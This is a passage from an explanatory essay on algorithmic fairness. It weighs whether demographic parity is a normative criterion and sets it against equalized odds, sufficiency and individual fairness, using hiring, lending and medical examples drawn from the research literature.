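For selective labels, the equivalent is to accept some people whom the system would normally reject. *Don't Throw it Away!* describes how to learn from these cases by weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of acceptance. If a bank accepts one in ten applicants of a certain type, each accepted applicant counts for ten. If it accepts one in a hundred, each counts for a hundred, so a single unexpected default can change the result considerably. The method doesn't work for types of applicant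 the bank never accepts, because there are no outcomes to weight.

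## What makes these criteria normative

A developer who has enough correct labels can repair the records and no longer needs equal selection rates as a substitute for the true labels, but some people want equal rates anyway. Strotherm and colleagues explain this demand by calling the criteria that ignore the labels normative. They say these criteria serve a result that people want to bring about, for example through a guideline, rather than a low error rate. The criteria allow more errors in return for equal selection rates. Strotherm and colleagues consider this reasonable even when the labels are correct, for example if discrimination caused the gap between the groups.

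Under separation, the gap in selection rates can be as large as the gap in base rates. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates whether the files contain 160 suitable women or 16. This requirement does not come from the data, so somebody has to justify it, and in the hiring example the justification has to outweigh at least 80 errors against the recorded labels.

A criterion can ignore the labels without being normative in this way. Fairness through unawareness, for example, restricts only which inputs the classifier may use and doesn't prescribe a distribution of outcomes. Selection rates of 56% and 44% also only describe outcomes until someone claims that they should be closer.

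### Three meanings of the word

"Normative" can mean that a criterion prescribes an outcome. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the word in this sense to the whole field, arguing that fair machine learning prescribes how its results should look, while ordinary machine learning tries to describe the world. Equalized odds is normative because an employer who adopts it requires equal error rates. Demographic parity is also normative, but it prescribes the distribution of the selections themselves.

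"Normative" can also mean that a criterion needs a value judgement from outside the data. The company cannot learn from its files whether men and women should have equal chances of an interview, which groups it should compare, or which differences between applicants would justify different treatment.

It can also mean that a criterion departs from the status quo. Grazioso and colleagues call independence "non-conservative" because enforcing it often changes the status quo, by which they mean each group's distribution of true labels. Whether it does depends on the data. If 60% of the women were suitable as well, the perfect classifier could satisfy parity without changing any decisions. Parity would still prescribe equal rates and need a justification.

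In this definition, the status quo means the labels, not current practice. A bank whose clerks turn away many women who would repay has to change its practice to satisfy equal opportunity, even though a perfect classifier always satisfies that criterion. Departing from the status quo does not necessarily help the disadvantaged group. In the American health programme, black patients were already selected at a higher rate than white patients, so parity would have given them fewer places.

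### Preserving or transforming bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, turn the perfect classifier into a test for sorting fairness metrics. A metric is bias-preserving if a perfect classifier always satisfies it. Every other metric is bias-transforming. They applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias-preserving:

| Does a perfect classifier satisfy the metric? | Number | Examples |
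|---|---|---|
| Always | 11 | Equalized odds, equal opportunity, equal precision, equal accuracy |
| If it can predict perfectly without explicitly using the protected characteristic | 2 | Fairness through unawareness |
| Not always | 7 | Demographic parity, conditional demographic parity, counterfactual fairness |

The figure of 13 includes the two metrics in the middle row, so only 11 meet the definition without a further condition. One of those 11, treatment equality, is doubtful because it compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups, and for a perfect classifier that ratio is zero divided by zero.

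Wachter and colleagues define social bias unusually broadly, as any systematic preference for making positive decisions about one group relative to another, and they call the concept neutral. The gap between 60% and 40% is therefore a bias whether recruiters were prejudiced or the men were better qualified. Calling the gap a bias does not by itself show that preserving it is wrong.

The two names also suggest more than the definition contains. A bias-preserving metric permits the gap but does not require it, since a lottery satisfies equalized odds with equal selection rates. "Bias-transforming" covers every other metric, including some terrible rules. A requirement to select women at half the men's rate would qualify, because a perfect classifier does not always satisfy it. Wachter and colleagues say that a metric is not appropriate to use just because it is bias-transforming.

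They argue against relying on bias-preserving metrics because such metrics treat the status quo as a neutral starting point. They illustrate the problem with the algorithm that predicted English school-leavers' grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It fitted each school's grades to the school's earlier results, so strong pupils at weak schools received lower marks than they deserved. After public protest, the authorities raised marks to match teachers' predictions. That removed an error affecting individual pupils, but it did nothing about the unequal schooling that had held down some schools' results. Matching error rates across groups can correct that kind of error, but it cannot reveal unequal schooling, because the results of unequal schooling are part of the label.

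Wachter and colleagues are less convincing when they describe the choice among bias-preserving metrics as an engineering decision. A perfect classifier satisfies all of these metrics at once, and the theorems about their incompatibility exclude this case. But real classifiers make mistakes, and the choice of metric affects how those mistakes are distributed. ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on bias-preserving metrics in the COMPAS dispute, but they disagreed about which defendants should bear the burden of the errors.

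### Using the labels is a value judgement too

The main objection to Strotherm and colleagues' claim is that criteria that use the labels are just as normative. Under equalized odds, an employer may select a smaller share of women than of men if a smaller share of women are labelled suitable. The employer then treats the label as a legitimate reason for the difference, which the data does not establish. Wachter and colleagues point out that equalized odds is conditional demographic parity with the label as the chosen factor. Choosing the label is the same kind of decision as choosing department in the Berkeley case, which led to a long argument. The choice of label attracts less attention because the dataset already contains a column called "ground truth".

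Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that enforcing demographic parity implies that the groups are, on average, equally deserving of the outcome, whatever their labels. In their view, enforcing equalized odds implies only that groups of people with the same label are equally deserving.

They connect this with two philosophical ideas of equal opportunity. The formal version requires that a position be open to everyone and that the employer judge applicants only by relevant criteria, even if those criteria are closely related to sex. The substantive version also requires that everyone have had a real chance to become qualified. If the job requires a computer science degree, a company that selects everyone who has one satisfies the formal version, but a defender of the substantive version would first want to know why fewer women have the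 degree.

The objection defeats the claim that only criteria that ignore the labels are normative, but parity still differs from equalized odds because it fixes the relation between selection rates directly. An employer who adopts equalized odds judges that the labels are good enough to justify unequal rates, and the labels then limit how unequal the rates can be. Parity can therefore require errors even from someone who knows every label, which equalized odds never does. Parity can override labels that are accurate and relevant, while equalized odds can perpetuate prejudice in the labels.

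Wachter and colleagues argue that bias-transforming metrics are also more open, because people using them must decide explicitly which biases a system should have. This is clearest for conditional parity, where someone has to name the factor to condition on. It is less clear for demographic parity, which an employer can adopt with as little thought as equalized odds.

A defender of parity also has to explain why equality between groups matters in itself. Weerts and colleagues mention the levelling-down objection, discussed by the philosopher Derek Parfit, that one can achieve equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. The company would do this if it reached parity by rejecting 120 suitable men instead of selecting 80 more women. Both solutions satisfy demographic parity, so its defender needs a further reason to prefer one to the other.

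### Assuming that the groups are equal

The best-known argument for parity begins with an assumption about ability. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities an employer would like to base a decision on, such as skill at programming. The observed space contains what the employer can measure, such as grades and CVs. The decision space contains the employer's decisions.

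The paper describes two opposing worldviews about how measurements relate to the qualities they are meant to capture. "What you see is what you get" assumes that the measurements reflect the qualities accurately. The structural bias worldview assumes that measurement adds differences between groups. People who hold the second view often also accept an axiom the paper calls "We're all equal", which says that the groups do not differ in the qualities themselves.

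As Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) reconstruct it in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, the resulting rule is that an employer should use independence if and only if the measurements are biased and the groups are equal in the relevant qualities. Under those conditions independence does not conflict with accuracy, because a classifier that identified ability perfectly would select from each group at the same rate. The dispute between the worldviews is then about facts, and anyone who wants a classifier to measure ability correctly could accept independence without holding any particular view about justice.

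Hertweck and colleagues make a related criticism. Friedler's team define "fairness" to mean that people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions, and "non-discrimination" to mean that the gap between groups does not grow noticeably from the construct space to the decisions. Both definitions describe distances, though their names make them sound like moral principles. A reader could accept every theorem and still deny that anyone is owed an equal selection rate.

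"We're all equal" is also ambiguous. Its literal meaning is that male and female applicants are equally able today. Strotherm and colleagues, following Reuben Binns, take it to mean that the groups differ only because of structural disadvantage, so that women would have had the same programming experience if adults had encouraged them as much as boys. This second reading allows for a real difference between today's applicants. On the first reading, parity can correct errors in the labels. On the second, the labels may be right, and in that case parity introduces real errors that need a moral justification.

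Poe and El Mestari reject the whole approach. They argue that the construct space is unknowable, so anyone who claims that measurement distorts it is assuming knowledge of it. They add that Friedler's team assume decision-makers want to measure something abstract like creditworthiness, when a bank may only want to know who will default. In their view, if measurements do distort the truth, the remedy is to choose better measurements rather than equalise results. They also accuse researchers of an is-ought fallacy, in which researchers call a gap they consider unjust "bias" and then treat an accurate statistic as wrong.

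A difference between groups in the labels does not show that the labels are mistaken, and anyone who wants equal selection rates for the sake of justice should say that this is their reason. Defenders of the perfect classifier also need a moral premise, because the accuracy of the labels does not show that selecting people by them is fair.

"Unknowable" is too strong as well, since Obermeyer and colleagues were able to measure how far health costs misrepresented patients' needs.

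Poe and El Mestari also claim that machine learning is most useless where gaps between groups are largest, because a script or a quota could produce equal results. A quota fixes how many women the company selects, but someone still has to choose them. If the company selects 240 of the 400 women at random, it will find about 96 of the 160 who are suitable, while a good classifier can find all 160.

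### Not making gaps larger

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, derive parity from a more modest aim. They write Y′ for the quality that really matters, Y for the recorded label and Ŷ for the output. For a yes-or-no decision, a classifier amplifies disparity if

|P(Ŷ = 1 | men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | women)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | men) − P(Y′ = 1 | women)|.

So the gap in selection rates may be as large as the real gap, but no larger. They then look for tests that always prevent amplification and never exclude a classifier that predicts Y′ perfectly. Which test meets both conditions depends on the worldview.

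If the groups are equal in Y′, any gap in the classifier's output is amplification, so only demographic parity avoids it, and a classifier that predicts Y′ perfectly satisfies demographic parity. If the labels are accurate, a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, which also avoids amplification because it never allows a gap wider than that between the base rates. Enforcing the wrong criterion for the worldview causes one of two problems: demographic parity rules out perfect accuracy where the groups really differ, and equalized odds can permit amplification where the labels are biased.

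The imperfect classifier in the hiring example, with its gap of 12 points, shows how much depends on the true number of suitable women:

| Women who are really suitable | Real gap | Does a gap of 12 points amplify it? |
|---|---|---|
| 160 (40%) | 20 points | No |
| 200 (50%) | 10 points | Yes |
| 240 (60%) | None | Yes |

Yeom and Tschantz consider both extreme worldviews unrealistic and add a family of intermediate ones, with a parameter for how biased the data are. They define amplification to show which factual assumption leads to which test, and do not expect anyone to measure it directly, since Y′ is usually unobservable.

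This argument gives only limited moral support for parity. It supports equal rates only if the groups really are equal, and it allows a real gap whatever the cause. It also depends only on the size of the gap. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women are suitable, a company that selects 40% of the men and 60% of the women does not amplify anything under the definition, although it has reversed the difference. A company that picks only suitable men and only unsuitable women can also pass.

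Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that avoiding amplification is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Correcting a historical wrong may justify a larger gap in favour of an oppressed group. Some aims, such as adequate representation of a group, are unrelated to the individual applicant's qualities. They therefore recommend using their tests to flag suspicious models for investigation, and they decline to offer an algorithm that removes the gap.

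Weerts and colleagues have a similar worry about turning the metric into a target. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If recruiters judge everyone carefully and select men and women at equal rates, the equal rates may indicate a fair process. If the company gets the same rates by adding women at random, they no longer indicate that.

### Correcting for injustice

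Hertweck and colleagues try to turn Friedler's rule into a properly moral one. They add a fourth space, for the potential a person has at birth, and call whatever separates that potential from later ability "life's bias". Schools, family income and stereotypes all contribute to it. In Binns's lending example, women may have worse repayment records because bank clerks gave men more time to pay, which is a measurement error. Or women may actually find it harder to repay because more of them are single parents, which is life's bias. The women aren't responsible for the disadvantage in either case, so a principle that corrects for measurement error seems to cover life's bias as well.

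Not every such influence is unjust. Some people develop their abilities less than others because they choose to do other things. Some philosophers hold that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do not treat other children unjustly, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and produces differences between groups. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality that people are not responsible for. They would correct more of these differences than John Rawls, who accepted some inequalities due to natural talent if they benefit the worst-off. Deciding when parity is due therefore requires a view of justice as well as the facts.

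With these qualifications, the rule is to use independence if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement is biased or life's bias is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues consider this the most natural moral reading of Friedler's position and give a counterexample to each half of the rule.

The first case concerns a severe congenital disorder. Every child has the same innate risk, but pollution during pregnancy increases it. Discrimination has kept one group of mothers poor, so they live near chemical factories and more of their children develop the disorder. A treatment before birth prevents it but causes regular migraines, and a perfect test identifies which children need the treatment. The groups have equal potential, the difference between them is unjust, and the test makes no errors, so the rule requires equal treatment rates.

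Suppose that 30 in 1,000 children in the poorer group would develop the disorder, and 10 in 1,000 in the other. To equalise the treatment rates, doctors would have to leave 20 sick children in the poorer group untreated, give 20 healthy children in the other group a treatment that causes migraines and doesn't benefit them, or do some of each. Every child is best off with the correct decision, so any departure from perfect accuracy harms someone without helping anyone else, and no one has a claim against the perfect test. Hertweck and colleagues stress that this is stronger than a utilitarian argument, which would allow some people to lose so that others gain more.

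The example refutes the rule as a general statement, but it applies less to hiring because it depends on a false positive harming the person who receives it. An applicant whom the company wrongly labels suitable may be glad of the interview. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many supposed benefits are mixed. A student can suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner on parole who reoffends may end up with a worse record. Loans are the clearest case. Weerts and colleagues account for this in their framework, in which the fairness of a distribution depends on both how the outcome affects people and what caused the inequality. In their examples, every applicant benefits from an interview, but a loan harms a borrower who defaults.

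The second counterexample is meant to show that parity can be required even when there has been no injustice. After a flood, an algorithm decides where to send rescue drones. One group lives mainly in a densely populated city and the other mainly in the suburbs, because both have a slight innate preference for neighbours like themselves. A drone sent to the city is more likely to save somebody, so an algorithm that maximises rescues gives city dwellers perhaps ten times the chance of survival. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone equally needs saving, and that nobody should face a much higher risk of death because of where they live. They would make the chances more equal, but not fully equal, because the number of lives saved also matters.

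They concede that this case is less robust than the first. It also depends on how the label is defined. If the label is "a drone sent here would save someone", positive labels are more common in the city, and equal rates conflict with them. If the label is "needs rescuing", everyone stranded by the flood has a positive label. Equal opportunity then also requires equal rates, and a perfect classifier would satisfy both criteria by sending help to everyone. The intuition about the flood may therefore support basing the decision on need rather than on parity as such.

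### Equal rates now, smaller gaps later

Another kind of argument concerns the future effects of these criteria. Strotherm and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a company hires few women as developers, the profession becomes less attractive to women, fewer of them qualify, and the company hires fewer still. Equal selection rates might break the circle, whatever caused the original gap. Such effects are hard to study in practice, so researchers mostly rely on mathematical models and simulations, whose results depend on the assumptions.

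*Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen et al., 2019) gives the most favourable result for parity. In its model, even perfectly accurate classifiers that satisfy almost all the common fairness criteria can keep two groups unequal indefinitely. Only demographic parity starts a virtuous circle, after which accurate classification also produces equal rates of positive decisions.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 60% of next year's applicants of either sex are suitable if the company selects at least half of that sex's applicants this year, and 40% are suitable otherwise. A perfect classifier selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women, so next year's base rates are again 60% and 40%, and the gap never closes. If the company instead selects 60% of both sexes for one year, it makes 80 errors that year. From the next year on, 60% of both sexes are suitable, so the perfect classifier satisfies parity.

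In the same example, the company could also reach parity by selecting only 40% of each sex. This would close the gap just as fast, but by lowering the men's base rate to 40%. In *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality*, Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2019) found this danger in a more general model. In their model, parity can bring groups to equality when unconstrained selection would not, and under some conditions it improves the qualifications of all groups, but the groups may also end up less qualified than before. Parity can even prevent equality where unconstrained selection would have led to it.

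These models describe how selection changes a group's qualifications, but not why individuals decide to qualify. Coate and Loury (1993) model that decision in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* Two groups, say women and men, start with the same abilities and the same costs of becoming qualified. Employers see each applicant's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the applicant is qualified. If employers believe that few women are qualified, they demand a higher test result from them. Fewer women then find it worthwhile to qualify, and the employers' belief comes true.

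Coate and Loury then require employers to give both groups the better job at the same rate. This may lead employers to expect the same of both groups, and the stereotype disappears. But employers may also continue to believe that few women are qualified and meet the requirement by lowering the standard for them. What matters to a woman deciding whether to qualify is how much it would raise her chance of the job, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With invented figures:

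| Standard for women | Selected if qualified | Selected if unqualified | Gain from qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Moderate | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Very lenient | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

Moving from a very strict standard to a moderate one increases the incentive to qualify. Moving from a moderate standard to a very lenient one halves that incentive, so fewer women may qualify and the stereotype survives. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. Employers would return to the old pattern if the requirement ended, so it would have to be permanent.

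Perfect prediction has opposite effects in the two kinds of model. If employers in Coate and Loury's model could see exactly who was qualified, they would have no reason to consider anyone's group. Men and women would then benefit equally from qualifying, so the gap would disappear. In Paaßen and colleagues' model, the perfect classifier sustains the gap because each generation's qualifications depend on how the last one fared.

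*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) divides the labour market into temporary and permanent jobs and requires equal selection rates only for entry into the temporary ones. Workers still have an incentive to perform well because employers can choose the best performers for permanent jobs. Those who perform well improve their group's reputation, which makes it easier for later members to invest in their skills. Under particular market conditions, this leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than under a rule that ignores group membership, and employers can eventually stop applying the constraint.

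Lending introduces another risk, which Wachter and colleagues also mention: equal approval rates may give loans to people who cannot repay them and drive some into bankruptcy. Liu and colleagues (2018) model this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, and they ask what one round of lending does to each group's average score. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. A loan to someone who repays with probability p then changes the score by an average of

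75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive if p is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a good loan, the bank breaks even at p = 80%. For applicants between 67% and 80%, loans lose money for the bank but raise the average score. Parity benefits a disadvantaged group as long as the additional loans go to people in this range. Below it, each loan lowers the group's average, and with enough of them the group ends up worse off than if the bank had lent it nothing.

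Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can help or harm a group in this way. In their model, a bank that only maximises profit does not lower any group's average score, because they assume that every loan worth making for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. The model covers a single round and leaves out changes in people's behaviour, so it can't capture the vicious circles that motivate the other models. They also find that parity helps under a wider range of conditions if the scores underestimate a disadvantaged group's ability to repay. For example, an applicant who appears to have a 60% chance of repaying may actually have a 75% chance, so a loan that looks harmful would raise the group's average score.

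## The argument from the perfect classifier and the replies

Whatever parity does to a group in the long run, its critics usually make a different complaint. They hold that parity cannot be a sound test of fairness, because it condemns a classifier that is right about everybody. Hardt and colleagues make the point in one sentence about loan defaults. Written out, the argument has three premises:

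1. A perfect classifier treats each person as the facts warrant.
2. Treatment that the facts warrant is not unfair.
3. A sound criterion of fairness never condemns treatment that is not unfair.

When base rates differ, a perfect classifier fails demographic parity. Parity therefore condemns treatment that is not unfair, and so it is unsound.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep parity has to reject a premise. Premises 1 and 2 are general claims, but the critic needs only one perfect classifier that treats people fairly while selecting two groups at different rates. Showing that recruiters' labels are unreliable defends parity in hiring, but not in medicine. Defending parity everywhere would require rejecting premise 3 or finding a fault in every case.

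### Is the label the relevant fact?

Premise 1 fails when the labels are wrong. If recruiters overlooked 80 suitable women, a classifier that copies their decisions does not treat those women as the facts warrant.

Critics can answer by restricting the premise to labels that record events, such as a loan default. This removes the clearest counterexamples, but an event can partly result from how an institution treated someone. Suppose a bank charges women 12% interest and men 6%. More women default because their payments are higher. A classifier could predict every default correctly, and the bank could then cite those defaults as its reason for refusing women.

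A perfect classifier can also treat people differently because of luck. Two borrowers may be equally careful and have the same income, but one will default because their employer closes next year. The classifier approves one and refuses the other, although neither has done anything to justify the difference. A critic can reply that banks lend because they expect repayment, not to reward carefulness, so the future default is the relevant fact. That reply is fair for loans but weaker for detention, since many people think nobody should lose their liberty over something they have not yet done.

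Critics also argue that the remedy for bad labels is better labels, not equal selection rates. Sharad Goel, who worked on the study of Broward County defendants, makes a similar argument in the announcement of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. He says it is often preferable to treat similarly risky people alike, using the most accurate risk estimates available, though he adds that this strategy is not universally applicable. Using better labels is good advice where they exist. But an employer who has only the old recruiters' decisions cannot do so yet, and until it has better labels, its classifier's accuracy is no evidence for premise 1.

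### From a correct prediction to a fair decision

Even a label that records exactly the right fact doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, distinguishes the prediction, the decision, and the rule that connects them. The prediction and the decision coincide in the hiring example, because everyone the classifier marks suitable gets an interview, but they differ in other settings.

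Suppose a model predicts perfectly who will fall behind with the rent. A landlord could use it to reject those people, and a county could use it to offer them help. If one ethnic group falls behind twice as often as another, the landlord rejects its members twice as often and the county helps them twice as often. Both use the same predictions, so accuracy cannot be what makes either policy fair.

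Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so we have to examine the organisations that use them. This counts against both premise 2 and parity, since equal selection rates are also a statistical property.

The argument also depends on a non-comparative idea of justice, which considers only a person's own relevant qualities. Tang and colleagues distinguish this from comparative justice, which also considers what others can claim. In their example of a music school admitting violin students, the non-comparative view holds that the school treats an applicant justly if its decision reflects her ability to succeed in the programme, and a perfect classifier achieves this for everyone. On the comparative view, the school may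 also have to consider how different groups fare. Tang and colleagues also distinguish sharing out places among this year's applicants from correcting past wrongs, for instance by admitting a student whom the school wrongly rejected before. The school can't settle claims about past wrongs just by predicting who will succeed on the violin.

The argument therefore depends on what "the facts" means, and the phrase must mean the same thing in both premises. If it means the outcome that the label records, premise 2 is a contestable moral claim. If it means everything that bears on a just decision, including past wrongs, premise 2 is hard to dispute but premise 1 is implausible, because hardly any label records all of that.

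Critics have two answers, the first of which concerns responsibility. They say an employer did not cause unequal schooling and should not have to repair it by interviewing people who cannot do the job. Tang and colleagues describe a "local" view of justice that would support this answer, because it applies principles of justice only between parties in a certain relationship, such as a school and its applicants. The answer has some force for a small company, but less for a government or an institution that helped to create the gap.

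The other answer is to claim only that the predictions are fair and leave open whether the decisions are. This claim is easier to defend, but parity is usually a requirement on decisions, so the fairness of the predictions would no longer show that parity is unsound.

### What a criterion is for

If a criterion states a necessary condition of fairness, Premise 3 is true by definition, because a single fair case that fails the criterion refutes it. People who treat a failed test as proof of unfairness are using the criterion as a necessary condition. Criteria also have two weaker uses.

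A criterion might identify one consideration among several, so unequal selection rates could count against a system and still be outweighed. In the same way, a promise counts for something even when it is not wrong to break it to save a life. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) finds serious flaws in demographic parity but also holds that considerations of fairness inherently "pit different equities against each other". A critic can reply that an outweighed consideration should leave something to regret, and nobody regrets that an accurate test finds a disease more often in the sex that has it more often. This reply shows that unequal rates do not always matter. They might still matter where places are scarce and everybody wants one, but a defender of the criterion has to explain why.

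Failing a fairness criterion might also be a warning sign of prejudice. Suppose an auditor checks 100 employers, of whom 30 have prejudiced labels. If 27 of those 30 fail the parity test and 35 of the other 70 also fail, then a failure raises the probability of prejudice from 30% to 44% (27 of 62). That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove prejudice. Critics can answer that base rates nearly always differ, so nearly all 100 employers would fail a strict test, and a test that everyone fails gives the auditor no information. Parity can therefore work as a warning sign only if the test tolerates small gaps.

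Insisting on premise 3 also has a drawback. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of group, label and output. All three families, independence, separation and sufficiency, are oblivious. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different underlying causes, which people may judge differently, can have the same joint distribution, so no oblivious criterion can distinguish them.

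The perfect classifier in the hiring example selects 360 men and 160 women whether the recruiters judged everyone correctly or overlooked 80 women. If the first case is fair, then under premise 3 a criterion must not classify it as unfair. An oblivious criterion must then also pass the second case, which is unfair, because the figures are the same. An oblivious criterion that satisfies this rule against false alarms will therefore miss biased labels whenever the figures could also have come from a fair process.

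### Dwork and colleagues' complaints

Unfair systems can also satisfy parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), the source of the 2012 criticism, gives three examples.

In one example, nobody intends any harm. The most talented students in a minority culture go into science and engineering, and the less talented go into finance. In the majority culture it is the other way round. An organisation that wants the most talented people and looks for economists in both groups picks less talented members of the minority, even though it selects them at exactly the rate the fairness criterion requires.

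Another case is a hostile company that deliberately shortlists weak minority candidates. Dwork and colleagues report a milder version, in which firms facing audits of their interview numbers invite enough minority candidates but take less care to find the best ones.

The last example is targeting within a group. An advertiser advertises a product to the members of one group who are likely to want it and to members of another group who almost certainly don't. The two groups see the advertisement equally often, but nearly all the clicks come from the first.

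Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, calculate how large a disparity equal admission rates can hide. In their example, a college admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups, but the share of admitted students who finish their degree is 20 percentage points lower in the protected group. If a completed degree has a monetary value of 170,000 and every other outcome has none, the protected group's applicants are worse off than the other group's by 0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000 = 27,200 on average. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the college should improve completion rates, which changing the admission rule alone may not do.

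As an alternative, Dwork and colleagues propose individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is the distance between two people for the task, M gives each person's chances of each outcome, and D is the difference between the two people's chances. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. Someone has to supply d, which Dwork and colleagues regard as one of the most challenging parts of their proposal.

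They did not abandon parity, however, and one of their examples shows why. In a population of 1,000, 100 people belong to a protected group. Ninety of them have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900 people. A hostile lender shows everyone with a low score an offensive advertisement that drives them away. This satisfies individual fairness because the lender treats similar people alike, but parity would rule it out because it drives away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else.

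Requiring both parity and individual fairness in full would force the lender to treat practically everyone the same. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest keeping parity between groups and individual fairness within each group, while relaxing the requirement to treat similar people from different groups alike. In hiring, this would mean treating the strongest women roughly like the strongest men, and women of similar ability alike. A company could then no longer deliberately choose weak women. So their complaints are at least as good a reason to add a condition to parity as to drop parity.

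### Räz's defence

The philosopher Tim Räz (2021) defends parity (independence) in *Group Fairness*. He examines the objections of Dwork's and Hardt's teams and finds the case against it "rather weak". One of his replies is that people can manipulate separation and sufficiency too.

The hiring example supports his claim. The imperfect classifier satisfies separation while rejecting 32 of the 160 suitable women. If 32 of those 160 are single mothers, a hostile company can reject exactly those 32 and choose only women without children as the 48 unsuitable women it hires. The error rates stay equal for men and women.

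Sufficiency is just as easy to abuse. Suppose the company ignores grades and experience and selects everybody from one district and nobody from another:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First district, all selected | 450, of whom 315 suitable (70%) | 100, of whom 70 suitable (70%) |
| Second district, all rejected | 150, of whom 45 suitable (30%) | 300, of whom 90 suitable (30%) |

Sufficiency holds exactly, yet the company turns away 90 of the 160 suitable women and only 45 of the 360 suitable men. The problem shows up as a violation of demographic parity, because the company selects 75% of the men and 25% of the women.

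These examples undermine the idea that the risk of abuse is a reason to prefer the criteria that use labels. But separation does give a company less freedom to choose the wrong people as its predictions improve, and none if its error rates are zero. Under parity, that freedom stays the same no matter how good the predictions are.

Hardt and colleagues themselves objected that parity does not ensure fairness and that it rules out the ideal predictor. The first objection is true, but it refutes only the view that parity is sufficient for fairness, and parity could still be necessary. The second combines a loss of usefulness, which is not in itself unfair, with the claim that the ideal predictor does not discriminate, which premises 1 and 2 were supposed to establish. Räz also argues that independence plays a distinctive role in thinking about fairness and discusses how to balance it against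 other considerations.

In a later paper, *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2022) argues that individual fairness can be manipulated too, by "folding" the scores. Suppose the company leaves scores below 60 unchanged, reverses the order between 60 and 70, so that 61 becomes 59 and 69 becomes 51, and lowers every score above 70 by 20 points. No two applicants are further apart than before, so the new scores are still individually fair. If most women originally scored between 60 and 70, a threshold of 55 now selects the weaker half of them and rejects the stronger half, which is the abuse that individual fairness was meant to prevent. As a side effect, the company also loses everyone who scored between 70 and 75. Räz notes that group criteria would block some manipulations of this sort.

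### Does the Pokémon theorem change anything?

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that combining fairness criteria cannot, in general, make up for what each one misses. Each of their criteria compares two groups on the average of some function of people's features. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the classifier selects and 0 for the rest. They prove that if the groups' features differ in any way, then for any finite list of criteria that a system satisfies, there is another criterion that it violates.

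The proof represents each criterion as a direction in a space with infinitely many dimensions and the difference between the groups as an arrow in that space. A system satisfies a criterion when the criterion's direction is at right angles to the arrow. Even if every direction on the list is at right angles to the arrow, a criterion in the arrow's own direction detects the difference. Versions of the theorem cover error rates and calibration.

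The theorem supports Räz because it extends Dwork and colleagues' complaint, that parity can coexist with unfair treatment, to every finite list of fairness criteria, including lists that use labels. It doesn't affect the argument from the perfect classifier, because that argument concerns fair systems that fail a test, while the theorem concerns systems that pass.

The theorem also proves less about unfairness than it may appear to. The violated criterion can reflect any difference in features, such as the average length of applicants' hair, and need not involve the decisions at all. Even a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance violates some criterion of this kind. Matsui Smola and Smola sensibly recommend choosing criteria deliberately for each use. They suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice.

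### Hard cases

The critics' best example is diseases that are more common in one sex. A careful diagnosis records whether the patient has the disease, and, as with the congenital disorder, equal rates of treatment would harm some patients without helping others. Parity therefore cannot be a necessary condition of fairness in general. A lack of parity can still be a warning sign. Doctors have often missed heart attacks in women, so a lower rate of diagnosis among women deserves investigation even if part of the gap reflects a real difference in how common heart attacks are.

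Yeom and Tschantz give the example of physical strength, where parity between the sexes could make a model too inaccurate to be useful. They are right if the task is to predict strength, but an employer rarely wants strength for its own sake. If a job involves lifting 30 kilograms, a classifier that selects the strongest applicants can predict strength perfectly and still turn away women who could do the work. The label accurately measures strength, but the employer needs to know whether an applicant can do the job.

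#### An insurance price that fails every test

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that poses a problem for every family of criteria. A customer's claim depends on two permitted factors, X₁ and X₂. The expected claim is X₁, and X₂ affects only how widely claims vary around it. The protected characteristic D adds no information once the insurer knows both factors. The insurer charges X₁ and would charge the same if it knew D.

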